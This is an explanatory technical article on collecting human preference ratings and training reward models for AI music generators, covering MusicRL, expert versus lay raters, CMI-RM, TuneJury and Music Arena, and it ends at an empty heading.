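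The scores suggest how far the reward model's predictions had drifted. Training raised the average preference score from −1.5 to over 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 3 means that the new clips should win about 95% of the time. Raters preferred them 74% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of only about 1. The comparison is rough, because the version the researchers kept may have scored below the peak, and the reward model was trained on other people's choices. Still, the score rose about three times as much as the raters' choices imply, which is what one would expect from over-optimization.

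### How a weak predictor can help

A reward model that is wrong about 40% of pairs is a poor tool for choosing between two clips, because users would receive their favourite only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reinforcement learning makes better use of it, because it updates the generator's weights using thousands of scores. If the errors are random, they largely cancel out, and the model's weak tendency to score better music higher moves the generator in the right direction.

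A simple calculation shows how much this can achieve. Suppose that a listener's liking for clips and the clips' scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them. The score then picks the clip that the listener prefers with probability

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation of 0.31 between score and liking. If training raises the average score by three standard deviations and the relationship between score and liking stays the same, average liking rises by 3 × 0.31 = 0.93 standard deviations. The listener would then prefer a new clip to an old one about 74% of the time. The match with MusicRL-U's win rate is a coincidence, since Cideron and colleagues don't report the score change in standard deviations, but the calculation shows that a 60% predictor is compatible with a 74% win rate.

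Best-of-N selection could in principle achieve the same improvement with the same reward model, but raising the score by three standard deviations would require generating more than 400 clips for every prompt and keeping the best one. Reinforcement learning raises the generator's average score by that much, and generating each clip takes no more compute than before.

The calculation assumes that the correlation measured on the original generator's clips still holds after scores shift by three standard deviations. At that point, the average new clip has a score that only about one in 740 original clips would have reached. The reward model had few examples in that range to learn from, so its errors may no longer cancel out.

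### Users gave the feedback, raters judged the result

The preference model learned from choices by members of the public trying out a website. The raters who judged the final generators were selected for listening experience and written English, and they followed instructions. Cideron and colleagues call this a population gap and suggest that future work ask users themselves whether the music has improved.

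The MusicRL paper presents the gap between raters and users mainly as an argument for collecting feedback from users. Hired raters may live in different countries from a product's users and have different musical tastes. Their motives also differ, since users want music they enjoy and raters want to complete a task correctly. By this reasoning, the raters' preference for MusicRL-U is only indirect evidence that the public would prefer it.

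The instructions may also have favoured MusicRL-R. Raters had to consider match to the text, acoustic quality and overall appeal, and MusicRL-R's training rewarded the first two. The website's users had no such instructions, and neither text match nor acoustic quality predicted their choices well. A panel of users might therefore have preferred MusicRL-U to MusicRL-R, instead of finding them about equal. The users had also rated clips from a different version of MusicLM from the one the researchers retrained.

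### What followed

Later developers have managed with fewer human choices, or none. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) cites the amount of human annotation behind MusicRL as a reason to build preference pairs from automatic scores instead. In *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), a model trained on mean opinion scores ranks the song generator's outputs for DPO and then provides a reward for reinforcement learning. Fifty professional raters compared the finished system with five commercial ones. Its win rates ranged from 50.3% against Suno V5.5 to 66.7% against MiniMax Music 2.6, but these figures don't show how much of its quality came from the reward.

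In *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to MusicRL. They collected human preferences separately for musicality, lyric accuracy and match to the prompt, and trained a reward model for each. They applied DPO first, then ReFL, which adjusts the generator directly along the reward model's gradient. Like Cideron and colleagues, they put the riskier step last. They warn that ReFL is more susceptible to being "hacked" and that it mostly improves fine detail.

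Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used only about 2,000 preference pairs in *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, compared with 300,000 in MusicRL. Music experts ranked four versions of each song, and the researchers kept the pair with the largest difference in preference. This follows the MusicRL paper's suggestion that keeping only clear preferences could reduce noise. After DPO on these pairs, all five reported automatic scores rose. Musicality, for example, rose from 5.64 to 5.75 out of 10 on SongBench, a learned song scorer. The finished model also ranked fourth on a public leaderboard based on blind votes. But the report includes no listening test comparing the model before and after DPO, so it isn't clear whether people can hear the improvement.

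## Trained musicians and ordinary listeners as raters

MusicRL was trained on feedback from members of the public, while StepAudio 3 Music was trained on feedback from music experts. A developer who can afford only a few thousand ratings has to decide which kind of listener to pay. Trained listeners usually rate more consistently, so a developer needs fewer ratings. But this helps only if trained listeners rank the outputs as the audience would, and the evidence that they do is much stronger for loudspeakers than for generated music.

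### Three skills under one name

"Expert" can mean someone who hears faults that others miss, someone who applies a scoring guide consistently, or someone whose musical training has shaped their taste. A rater may have one of these traits without the others. A recording engineer may notice a faint click but have no useful opinion of the melody, and a conservatory student with firm opinions about melody may give the same clip a 6 on Monday and an 8 on Thursday.

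A listener's ability to notice faults and rate consistently depends on practice and good hearing. Acoustics Today (2013) describes loudspeaker tests in which even small hearing losses made listeners' ratings measurably less consistent. Both skills make ratings more precise, but trained listeners' tastes can also change which output wins. Whether that is an improvement depends on who will use the product.

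### Olive's loudspeaker tests

Sean Olive, a researcher at the audio company Harman, compared 12 trained listeners with 256 untrained ones in *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners* (2003). The untrained listeners were audio retailers, marketing and sales staff, professional audio reviewers and college students. Olive explains in *Part 1- Do Untrained Listeners Prefer the Same Loudspeakers as Trained Listeners?* (2008) that everyone rated the same four loudspeakers on an 11-point scale while listening to four pieces of music. The tests were double-blind, and a machine moved each loudspeaker into the same position before it played. Trained listeners gave lower scores, but both groups ranked the loudspeakers in essentially the same order.

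The groups differed far more in precision. Olive calculated an F-statistic for each listener, which compares how much their ratings differ between loudspeakers with how much they vary for the same loudspeaker. In Olive's *Part 2* (2008), the retailers' average F-statistic was 35% of the trained listeners', the reviewers' 20%, the sales staff's 10% and the students' 4%. The students gave all four loudspeakers similar, very high ratings. The reviewers' low average suggests that job title is a poor basis for hiring raters. Olive also cites research in which one trained listener was worth more than eight untrained ones.

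These results support paying for trained listeners when the question is about sound quality. The highest-rated loudspeakers also had the flattest frequency response, so listeners were responding to something instruments could measure. Harman's training software teaches people to identify and rate distortions. The study doesn't show that trained musicians and ordinary listeners would rank songs in the same order.

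### Three expert datasets

Researchers who built rating datasets for generated music have mostly hired musicians as raters. *MusicEval* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that judging melody, harmony and rhythm often requires professional knowledge. *SongEval* (Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to full-length songs with vocals, and *SongBench* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger collection rated by a more carefully selected panel.

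| | MusicEval | SongEval | SongBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 2,748 clips | 2,399 songs | 11,717 songs |
| Sources | 31 models from 21 systems | 5 generators, some real songs | 6 versions of 4 generators, some real songs |
| Raters | 2 conservatory teachers, 12 students | 16 people with musical training | 10 musicians chosen from 29 |
| Ratings per item | 5 | 4 | At least 3 |
| Qualities rated | Overall impression, match to prompt | Coherence, memorability, vocal phrasing, clear structure, musicality | Vocals, instruments, melody, structure, arrangement, mixing, musicality |
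| Scale | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–10 |

MusicEval covers many generators with clips that average about 22 seconds. SongEval covers only five generators, but its songs average three and a half minutes, long enough for a rater to hear whether the verses and choruses fit together. Longer songs cost more to rate. SongEval paid each annotator $5 per song, so four ratings of every song would come to about $48,000.

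Researchers can select raters for taste, as Wu and colleagues did for SongBench. They first asked 29 musicians to rank generators by quality and rejected anyone who got the order wrong. They then measured how strongly the remaining candidates' ratings correlated with those of four "elite experts", and how clearly the ratings separated different generators. The ten who did best on both measures became the panel.

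The panel therefore agrees partly because of how the researchers chose its members. A musician with good hearing but a different idea of a good song would have scored poorly on agreement with the elite four. Wu and colleagues also reviewed or excluded songs with widely varying ratings, which probably removed some songs that divide listeners. Yao and colleagues describe SongEval's scores as approximating a consensus of expert musicians, not personal taste.

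### Checking the raters

Experts get tired and distracted too, so these projects plant probe items among the clips. MusicEval included some real, human-made music and invalidated a rater's scores if they rated it below 3. It also played some clips twice and invalidated the rater's scores if the two ratings differed too much.

A rater who gave every clip a 3 would pass both checks. SongBench looked for such "straight-lining" directly. A deliberately bad clip, such as the monotone speech that Onda and colleagues used, would also catch it. Like MUSHRA's hidden reference, the real-music probe has the weakness of assuming that human work deserves a decent score. MusicEval's threshold is lenient enough, though, that an honest rater should seldom fail.

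Wang and colleagues' two datasets of generated sounds, TTA-Bench and AudioEval, both check raters by repeating clips, and allow the two scores to differ by up to two points on a 10-point scale. Someone choosing scores at random would pass 44% of such checks, so passing one is weak evidence of careful rating, but the chance of passing five in a row is under 2%. Repeated clips also test only consistency, so a rater who always marks down distorted guitars will still pass.

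TTA-Bench also adjusted the scores of raters who differed from the mean by more than four points. This adjustment reduces the effect of careless answers, but it also hides sincere disagreement and makes the panel look more reliable than it was.

### Songs from unfamiliar generators

A scoring model trained on expert ratings can predict ratings well for songs like those it was trained on but less well for new music. SongEval's best model achieved a song-level correlation of 0.92 for musicality on held-out songs from its own dataset. Those songs came mostly from the same five generators as the training data. Wu and colleagues tested the SongEval scorer on 352 songs from generators outside SongBench's training set. Its correlation with experts was 0.70, compared with 0.84 for their own model. Their model probably benefited from being trained on ratings from their own panel. One of the "unseen"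 generators, Suno v4.5+, was also closely related to versions in the model's training data.

In a test on pairs of songs, SongEval's scorer picked the experts' favourite 82% of the time when one song came from Suno and the other from LeVo, but only 55% when both came from Suno and 43% when both came from LeVo. With about 100 pairs in each group, the margin of error is around 10 percentage points, so neither of the same-generator results is distinguishable from guessing. SongBench's model scored 62% and 64% on those same-generator pairs, although it had trained on songs from both generators. Much of the SongEval scorer's high correlation may therefore come from telling good generators from bad ones, which doesn't help with best-of-N selection among one generator's songs.

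*The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest, run for a signal-processing conference, that tested this more widely. Teams received the SongEval data for training. One test set contained songs from the five familiar generators, and a harder set, which counted for 80% of the score, added songs from six new ones. Only four of the 18 submissions for overall musicality beat the baseline, SongEval's own model, which scored 0.510. The winner scored 0.575.

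That score combines several measures. The baseline's correlation alone, averaged over single songs and whole generators, was 0.63, compared with 0.94 on SongEval's own test songs. The new generators probably explain part of the drop, but the leaderboard combines the two test sets, so it doesn't show how much.

The contest also measured how well models identified the best songs. Its website, ASLP-lab's *Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2025), defines these as songs that experts rated 4 or higher out of 5. It used F1, which is 1 only if a model finds all the top songs and selects no others. No team exceeded 0.41. The team with the highest correlation had an F1 of 0.12, and the team with the best F1 had the lowest correlation. The organisers found that models often scored top songs too low. They still suggest using such models as rewards in reinforcement learning, which would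 push a generator towards the range where the models are weakest.

### Two panels, the same sounds

None of these datasets shows whether ordinary listeners would agree with the experts. In *TTA-Bench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked both groups to rate ten systems that generate everyday sounds from text, such as birdsong or a busy kitchen. The experts were three women from music schools, and the ordinary listeners were ten people from varied backgrounds. Three raters from each group scored every clip from 1 to 10.

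The table's first four numeric columns cover ordinary prompts, and the last covers prompts that combine rare or invented sounds. The rank correlations compare how the two groups ordered the ten systems.

| Measure | General raters | Experts | Difference | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, unusual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to prompt | 5.24 | 6.53 | +1.29 | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Enjoyment | 3.78 | 2.81 | −0.97 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
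| Complexity | 3.51 | 2.91 | −0.60 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Usefulness | 4.30 | 3.88 | −0.42 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Quality | 5.24 | 5.61 | +0.37 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

Trained musicians and ordinary listeners gave average scores that differed by a statistically significant amount on every measure except quality. These differences matter less than the rankings, because a panel that scores every system a point lower still ranks them in the same order. On ordinary prompts, the two groups ranked the systems similarly for usefulness, complexity and enjoyment. For quality and match to the prompt, the correlations between their rankings were too low to rule out chance.

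The experts and general raters gave similar quality scores on average, which Wang and colleagues interpret as general agreement, but the two groups differed widely on some systems. The general raters gave AudioLDM and AudioLDM 2 almost the same quality score, 5.25 and 5.29, while the experts gave them 3.44 and 6.84.

On unusual prompts, the experts' and general raters' rankings were almost unrelated. Experts rated Tango 2 best for quality, while general raters placed it eighth. Noise may be partly responsible, because the general raters' ten average quality scores all fell within one point of each other, so small errors could easily reorder them. The experts' averages spanned 3.4 points.

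With only three experts, one person's habits can shift the group's ratings. The significance tests treat the ten systems as the sample, so they show only that these three experts rated differently from these ten people, not that musicians in general would.

*AudioEval* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the same team's second dataset, contains ratings of 4,200 clips from 24 systems on the same five measures, again from three experts and three non-experts per clip. The non-experts gave higher scores than the experts for match to the prompt, the reverse of TTA-Bench, although the scoring guides were nearly identical. This difference probably has more to do with the particular raters or clips than with expertise, since it changed direction between two such similar studies. The AudioEval experts were also 39 to 43 years old and the non-experts 20 to 26, so some of the differences between the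 groups could be generational.

The two AudioEval groups' scores for single clips had correlations between 0.37 and 0.57, depending on the measure. For whole systems, every correlation was above 0.66. The study doesn't report how well raters agreed within each group, so it's hard to tell differences of opinion from random error. Even two groups with identical opinions would disagree somewhat, because an average of three ratings is noisy.

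AudioEval's prediction model offers a rough check on whether the two groups' opinions differ. If the groups shared the same opinions and differed only in random error, which the model can't predict, the correlation between them should be at least the product of the model's correlations with each group. That product is 0.47 for complexity (0.72 × 0.65) and higher for the other four measures. The lowest correlation between the groups was 0.37, so they probably differ in opinion on at least one measure. The check is only rough because the model's figures come from just 420 of the clips.

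The model, Qwen-DisQA, predicted both groups' ratings about equally well. Its correlation with single-clip scores averaged 0.73 for experts and 0.71 for non-experts. For whole systems, the correlation was 0.81 for experts and 0.86 for non-experts. These results only weakly support the idea that expert ratings are easier to learn. The gap was much larger for Audiobox Aesthetics, an existing scorer, whose enjoyment scores correlated at 0.53 with the experts' and 0.26 with the non-experts'. A developer who validated it only against expert ratings would have overestimated how well it predicts what non-experts enjoy.

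### Where the money should go

The argument for using experts is that each of their ratings contains less noise. In TTA-Bench, they cost only 22% more per clip than ordinary listeners (2.25 yuan against 1.85), so they would be a bargain if their advantage were anywhere near the eight-to-one advantage Olive reported. But experts may judge clips by different criteria than the audience does.

Experts are the better purchase when the budget is very small or their opinions are close to the audience's. Suppose one expert's rating has an error variance of 1, and one ordinary listener's has 8. Four experts reduce the variance to 0.25, and matching them takes 32 ordinary listeners. But suppose the experts' opinion of a clip also typically differs from the audience's by half a point, which adds 0.5², or 0.25, to the squared error. The four experts' total error as a guide to the audience is then 0.5,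 which 16 ordinary listeners can match. Hiring more experts can never reduce that error below 0.25, a level that 33 ordinary listeners can beat.

Experts are better suited to rating distortion, noise and mixing faults. For enjoyment, a developer should collect ratings from the intended audience, as Google did for MusicRL, or at least enough of them to check whether listeners agree with the experts' ranking.

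Developers can also model expert and public judgements separately. Qwen-DisQA has ten outputs, one for each combination of five measures and two groups, so a developer can reward the experts' view of quality and the public's view of enjoyment. Collecting ratings from both groups splits a small budget between two panels. Merging the ratings into one score by default would still be a mistake, because it would hide any disagreement between the groups.

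### Which listeners an average leaves out

Even a large panel of ordinary listeners can hide groups with different tastes. Acoustics Today (2022) describes headphone tests in Canada, the United States, Germany and China, in which trained and untrained listeners mostly preferred the same models. Listeners over 55 were the exception and tended to choose a brighter headphone with less bass. When listeners could adjust the sound themselves, their settings varied with age, gender and listening experience. The Audio Engineering Society reports that later analysis found three classes of listener with different headphone preferences, so a single average would not describe any of them exactly.

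Taste in songs probably varies more, and the expert panels are narrow. MusicEval includes only pop and classical prompts because most professional raters know those genres better than hip-hop or metal. This makes its ratings more reliable but gives the model no evidence about hip-hop or metal. SongEval covers nine genres in English and Chinese, including 145 hip-hop songs and 228 classed as world music. Yao and colleagues report their models' accuracy for each aesthetic quality but not for each genre, so a model could fail on hip-hop without much effect on the published figures. AudioEval's three experts all studied music performance or education in China, so their ratings can't show how listeners from other musical traditions would judge the same clips.

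Qwen-DisQA preserves some of the disagreement among raters by predicting the distribution of ratings on the ten-point scale as well as the average. But its training data contain only three ratings from each group for each clip, and a distribution doesn't show who disagreed. To find out that a song appeals to hip-hop fans and bores everyone else, a developer has to record what each rater normally listens to and recruit enough hip-hop fans to measure their opinion separately.

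## CMI-RM and TuneJury: reward models from few human comparisons

Google collected hundreds of thousands of human choices for MusicRL. Developers who cannot do this can ask an AI model to label extra pairs or combine small published datasets. Ma and colleagues trained CMI-RM on about 110,000 AI-labelled pairs and a few thousand human labels, while Kim and colleagues trained TuneJury on 17,554 human comparisons from four sources. Both models correctly predict about 72–73% of votes from a public website, but so does a scorer trained only on SongEval's expert ratings. When newer music generators arrived, the accuracy of CMI-RM and TuneJury fell to 54–56%, only slightly better than guessing.

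### A small network on frozen encoders

Like MusicRL's preference model, CMI-RM and TuneJury build on networks already trained on music. These networks, called encoders, turn music into embeddings. Their weights stay fixed ("frozen") during preference training, and only a small network on top, called the head, learns from people's choices.

In TuneJury, CLAP embeds the clip and the text prompt as 512 numbers each, and MERT embeds the clip as another 1,024. The head passes these 2,048 numbers through four hidden layers and outputs one score. Because a clip's embedding never changes, developers can compute it once, and training the head then takes minutes on a single graphics card.

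CMI-RM accepts lyrics and a reference recording as well as a text description, because many newer generators do. A frozen encoder, MuQ-MuLan, processes all these inputs and the generated clip. The trainable part combines the pieces of the prompt, relates them to the clip, and outputs separate scores for musicality and for how well the clip matches the prompt.

This design suits small datasets because a vote records only which clip won, which is at most one bit of information. A few thousand votes may be enough to teach a network which features of music people like, but not how to recognise those features in sound. The head can still memorise its training pairs. TuneJury's head has 2.8 million weights, about 160 for every pair, and CMI-RM's has about 30 million, so both teams stop training early. CMI-RM's final stage lasts 250 steps of 48 examples, less than two passes through its 6,647 human-labelled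 examples.

The drawback is that the head cannot use information the encoder has discarded. Kim and colleagues replaced the CLAP and MERT encoders with MuQ-MuLan and trained on the same data. Accuracy on Ma and colleagues' test pairs rose from 73.8% to 76.8%, although the new head had only a quarter as many weights. Correlation with MusicEval's musicality ratings rose from 0.71 to 0.78, but correlation with another set of ratings fell slightly. Each figure comes from a single training run, but changing the encoder generally helped more than changing the mix of training data, and it required no new votes.

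### 110,000 labels from an audio-language model

Ma and colleagues generated music with 23 open and commercial systems. They had Qwen3-Omni, an audio-language model (a language model that accepts sound as input), compare about 130,000 pairs of clips. For each pair, it judged which clip was more musical and which better matched the prompt. Judgments like these, made by an AI model instead of a person, are called pseudo-labels.

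Language models often favour an option because of its position, so the researchers asked about every pair twice, with the clips in opposite orders. The clip labelled A in each pair won 52% of the musicality judgements when it came first and 59% when it came second. The researchers kept only the pairs for which both answers stayed the same when the order changed, which left about 110,000.

This filter removes judgements that depend on position, but not those that reflect a consistent bias. If Qwen3-Omni always chose the louder clip, it would give the same answer in both orders and the label would pass. Its musicality judgements matched human choices only about 60% of the time on both of the benchmark's sets of pairs. That figure may be too low, because the benchmark seems to count unusable answers as errors. This would explain why an older model, Qwen2-Audio, scored 8.6% on one set, far below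 the 50% expected from guessing.

A version of CMI-RM trained only on the pseudo-labels reached 70.8% on musicality on that set, compared with 60.4% for Qwen3-Omni. Some of the difference may come from those unusable answers. A model can also outperform the source of its labels if the errors in those labels are partly random, because random errors tend to cancel out over many examples.

CMI-Pref contains judgments of 4,027 pairs by 31 human annotators, who answered the same two questions as Qwen3-Omni, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote a short explanation. When three annotators judged the 500 test pairs again, they matched the original labels 75.2% of the time for musicality and 75.0% for match to the prompt. By the calculation used for MusicRL, 75% agreement implies an accuracy ceiling between 75% and 85%, so CMI-RM's 78.2% on musicality is close to the ceiling or moderately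 below it.

### With and without pseudo-labels

CMI-RM trains on the pseudo-labels first, then on human labels from CMI-Pref and MusicEval. The table shows what each stage contributes. The CMI-Pref and PAM columns average the results for musicality and for how well the music matches the prompt. PAM is a set of 500 human-rated clips that CMI-RM did not train on.

| Training data | Music Arena accuracy | CMI-Pref accuracy | PAM correlation | MusicEval correlation |
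|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels only | 64.3% | 71.1% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Human labels only | 71.3% | 72.2% | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Pseudo-labels, then human labels | 73.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 | 0.83 |

Adding pseudo-labels to the human labels improved accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on Music Arena, or 28 of its 1,340 pairs, and by 3.9 points on CMI-Pref. The improvement on MusicEval looks much larger, with the correlation rising from 0.50 to 0.83, but it is hard to trust. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues trained four variants on pseudo-labels and both human datasets, and all four had a MusicEval correlation of about 0.47, including one that used the same formula as the main model to convert scores into ratings. The improvement on MusicEval may therefore come more from differences between training runs than from pseudo-labels.

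The benefit of pre-training on pseudo-labels also depended on label smoothing. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a model that already picks the labelled winner can always reduce its loss by widening the score gap, so it becomes overconfident in labels that may be wrong. Ma and colleagues instead trained the model to give the labelled winner a 90% chance of being preferred, which makes the loss lowest at a score gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Pre-training raised musicality accuracy on CMI-Pref from 75.0% to 77.8% with smoothing, but only to 75.2% without it.

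Starting with only 4,000 pseudo-labels gave a final musicality accuracy of 72.6%, lower than using none, while 64,000 worked about as well as 110,000. Ma and colleagues suggest using more than ten times as many pseudo-labels as human labels. Training on 110,000 pseudo-labels alone achieved about the same average accuracy as training on some 3,500 human pairs, so one human label was roughly as useful as 31 pseudo-labels.

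Training on the human labels also changed what the model had learned from Qwen3-Omni. Its agreement with Qwen3-Omni on musicality judgements fell from 81% to 64%.

### Two scores that usually agree

CMI-RM's musicality and prompt-match scores have a rank correlation of 0.853. Ma and colleagues call this over-correlation and a sign that the model hasn't fully separated the two qualities. But the annotators also chose the same clip for both questions in 82% of cases. A correlation of 0.853 corresponds to about 82% agreement under the formula used to convert correlation into accuracy for MusicRL, so the model's scores are roughly as closely linked as the human labels.

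The annotators were asked to judge musicality independently of the prompt, but they may have found that hard. Giving the model the prompt raised its musicality accuracy from 70.2% to 75.6%. For example, muffled sound may seem like a fault until the listener reads that the user wanted lo-fi. Ma and colleagues also suggest that the prompt may help the model notice faults in the sound. A developer who wants separate rewards needs more cases where musicality and fit to the prompt conflict. CMI-Pref has only 718 of them, and annotators were less confident about those.

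Classical, jazz and pop also tend to get higher musicality scores than electronic and experimental music. This matters less when comparing two clips made from the same prompt, because they usually belong to the same genre. Ma and colleagues also found near-average accuracy on pairs from the lower-scoring genres. But a developer who kept only clips above a fixed score could remove much of the electronic music from a training set. The prompt-match score works better in English than in languages with little training data.

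### TuneJury's pooled comparisons

TuneJury's data comes from Music Arena, MusicPrefs, AIME and SongEval. SongEval contains ratings, so Kim and colleagues converted them into pairs, keeping only pairs of songs whose average ratings differed by at least 0.5 points. After setting aside clips for testing, they had 17,554 training pairs, of which 12,480 came from AIME.

TuneJury picked the listeners' choice in 70.9% of 2,035 held-out pairs, excluding ties. The researchers then retrained it four times, omitting one source each time. Each column in the table shows accuracy on test pairs from one source.

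| Source omitted | Training pairs | AIME | MusicPrefs | Music Arena | SongEval | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17,554 | 67.4% | 71.8% | 80.0% | 90.8% | 70.9% |
| AIME | 5,074 | 62.5% | 68.9% | 65.0% | 92.0% | 66.8% |
| MusicPrefs | 15,542 | 67.2% | 68.9% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 70.3% |
| Music Arena | 16,983 | 67.3% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 90.8% | 70.6% |
| SongEval | 15,063 | 68.6% | 71.8% | 75.0% | 81.5% | 70.6% |

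The Music Arena column is based on only 20 pairs, so one pair changes the accuracy by 5 points. SongEval's figures are high because its pairs exclude songs with similar ratings. Without SongEval's test pairs, TuneJury's overall accuracy falls from 70.9% to about 68%.

Omitting a source from training always lowered accuracy on that source's own test pairs, which suggests that each source contains information the others lack. The model still did much better than guessing on every omitted source, so the sources also have a lot in common.

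### Different listeners, different questions

Pooling the sources assumes that a win means the same thing in all of them. Music Arena's users vote on music they requested themselves. Crowdworkers judged fidelity and musicality for MusicPrefs, and musicians rated qualities such as memorability and coherence for SongEval. For half of AIME's questions, raters chose the clip that better matched a set of tags, and TuneJury's pool includes all 15,600 AIME comparisons. More than a third of the pool therefore seems to record which clip better matched the tags rather than which clip people preferred.

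MusicPrefs raters never saw the text prompts, but Kim and colleagues gave the prompts to TuneJury anyway so that it could process most sources the same way. This probably did little harm, because removing those prompts changed results on outside tests by no more than about 3 points. TuneJury makes little use of prompts. On the held-out pairs, adding the prompt changed its choice in 169 cases, and the new choice was right in 89 and wrong in 80. Its scores correlated at 0.61 with PAM's musicality ratings but only at 0.25 with PAM's ratings of how well a clip matched its prompt, so a developer should use a separate measure to check whether a generator follows instructions.

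In tests on data from outside the pool, adding more comparisons did not always help much. AIME supplied 71% of the training pairs, but omitting it changed accuracy only from 71.4% to 72.0% on CMI-Pref and from 71.9% to 71.3% on Music Arena's 1,340 benchmark pairs. The MusicEval correlation also hardly changed, though the PAM correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.48. Omitting just 571 Music Arena training pairs lowered accuracy on the Music Arena benchmark by 2.8 points, although it raised accuracy on CMI-Pref by 2.4. A few hundred votes that match the target task may therefore help more than thousands collected for a different one. But these are single training runs, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

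### What the score gap reveals

TuneJury's accuracy rises with the gap between the scores it gives two clips. Kim and colleagues divided the held-out pairs into ten groups of about 200 by the size of this gap. In the group with the smallest gaps, below 0.13, TuneJury was right 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing for a group of that size. With gaps of 2.64 or more, it was right 97% of the time. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of only 3.4 percentage points across the groups.

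A developer could use this to discard uncertain labels, but the 97% is misleading. Most of the widest gaps come from SongEval, which has deliberately large differences in quality. The largest gap for any Music Arena test pair was 2.44, so none reached the top group. In the group just below, with gaps from 1.67 to 2.64, TuneJury's average confidence was 88%, but it was right only 81% of the time.

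### The two models on the same tests

CMI-RM predicted 73.4% of the Music Arena benchmark votes and TuneJury 71.9%. SongEval's scorer, which was trained on expert ratings and does not take the prompt as input, predicted 73.9%. With 1,340 pairs, these differences are too small to show which model is best. On CMI-Pref musicality, CMI-RM led with 78.2%, against 72.4% for SongEval's scorer and 71.4% for TuneJury, but it was the only one of the three trained on CMI-Pref labels.

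The version of TuneJury that uses MuQ-MuLan, the same encoder as CMI-RM, scored 76.8% on CMI-Pref without pseudo-labels or CMI-Pref training data. Much of CMI-RM's lead over the standard TuneJury may therefore come from the encoder.

Ma and colleagues also had listeners compare clips that CMI-RM selected for 50 prompts. With clips from a small version of MusicGen, listeners significantly preferred the best of ten to the best of three. With a small version of Stable Audio Open, listeners had no significant preference between those two, or between the best of three and a single unselected clip. Kim and colleagues used TuneJury to optimize generators, and *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) uses it as a preference ranker in another text-to-music system.

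### Music Arena as a source of new votes

Most preference datasets are collected once and become outdated as generators improve. Music Arena keeps collecting votes by offering the public free music generation. A user types a request, and a language model screens it for copyrighted or offensive material and determines whether it calls for vocals. The site then chooses two suitable generators at random. It waits for both to finish, so that users can't judge them by speed, and hides the length of each clip.

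After listening to both clips, the user chooses one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals which generators made the clips only after this vote. To encourage clear choices, it lets users who pick a winner download that clip. This probably produces more usable votes, but some users who hear no real difference may pick a clip just to download it.

According to *Music Arena*, the site's users will probably be mostly Americans and AI enthusiasts, so their average preference may not match that of a wider audience. The site gives each user an anonymous identifier that links their votes, which could help researchers find groups with different tastes. It was designed to release its data every month, including the clips, listening times and any written comments.

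The site keeps collecting new comparisons, but in small numbers. In April 2026 it recorded 674. Users marked both clips as bad in 25% of them and declared a tie in another 10%. Kim and colleagues removed these and the comparisons with missing audio, which left 397 clear choices. At that rate, collecting as many choices as MusicRL used would take more than 60 years.

Kim and colleagues train on ties and Ma and colleagues drop them, but both teams discard "both bad" votes. Only these votes show that neither clip was good enough, but the Bradley–Terry model can't use them because it learns only from differences between clips.

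### Adjusting TuneJury for new generators

In February and March 2026, Music Arena's votes included clips from generators that appeared after TuneJury's training data ended. On 799 of these votes, TuneJury's accuracy fell to 53.7% and CMI-RM's fell to 56.1%. TuneJury overrated one of the new systems, ACE-Step Turbo Continuous. When listeners preferred the other clip, TuneJury scored the ACE-Step clip higher 74% of the time.

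TuneJury's confidence was no longer reliable either. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap above 1.2 means the favourite should win at least 77% of the time, but listeners agreed with TuneJury in only 62% of those cases. Kim and colleagues argue that the newer comparisons were also harder, because the generators had become more similar in quality.

They propose a correction called anchor calibration, which adjusts the scores of each generator without retraining the model:

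1. Score all the clips with TuneJury, keeping its weights fixed.
2. Give each generator an offset, β, to subtract from all its scores.
3. Fix the offset of one familiar generator, the anchor, at zero. Without this step, adding the same number to every offset would leave the predictions unchanged.
4. Collect some votes on the new generators and choose the offsets that best predict them, with a penalty on large offsets.

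The predicted chance that clip a, from generator A, beats clip b, from generator B, is then

P(a beats b) = σ([r(a) − β_A] − [r(b) − β_B])

where r is TuneJury's original score. Suppose a new generator's clips score 0.6 below the anchor's, so TuneJury expects them to win 35% of the time. If listeners choose them 60% of the time, they should score about 0.4 above the anchor's. An offset of −1.0 makes that correction by raising every score for the new generator by one point. With only a few votes, the penalty would keep the offset closer to zero.

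Kim and colleagues tested anchor calibration on 299 held-out votes from February and March. It raised accuracy from 55.1% to 57.0% with ten votes, and to about 61% with 250. Retraining a model with 250 new votes also reached 57.0%, so they claim that anchor calibration needs 25 times less data.

That claim depends on a weak comparison. The retrained models were trained on 571 older Music Arena pairs plus the new votes, not on TuneJury's full training set. Adding 250 votes improved their accuracy by only 1.4 points, or about four of the 299 test votes. Because this gain is so small, a slight change in either method's results could greatly change the ratio. The 5-point accuracy gain from about 100 votes is stronger evidence for anchor calibration.

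The offsets did not help predict the next month's votes. TuneJury's uncorrected accuracy in April was 64.0%, and offsets based on 30 votes from February and March lowered it to 61.1%. Offsets based on all 598 available votes gave 64.2%. Even offsets fitted to April's own votes did not improve accuracy. Kim and colleagues therefore present the method as a repair for particular generators rather than a routine monthly update.

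Anchor calibration also can't help with best-of-N selection from a single generator. The clips all have the same offset, which cancels out when one score is subtracted from another, so TuneJury's choice doesn't change. The method can still correct a ranking of different generators.

### Are 32,000 human pairs worth collecting?

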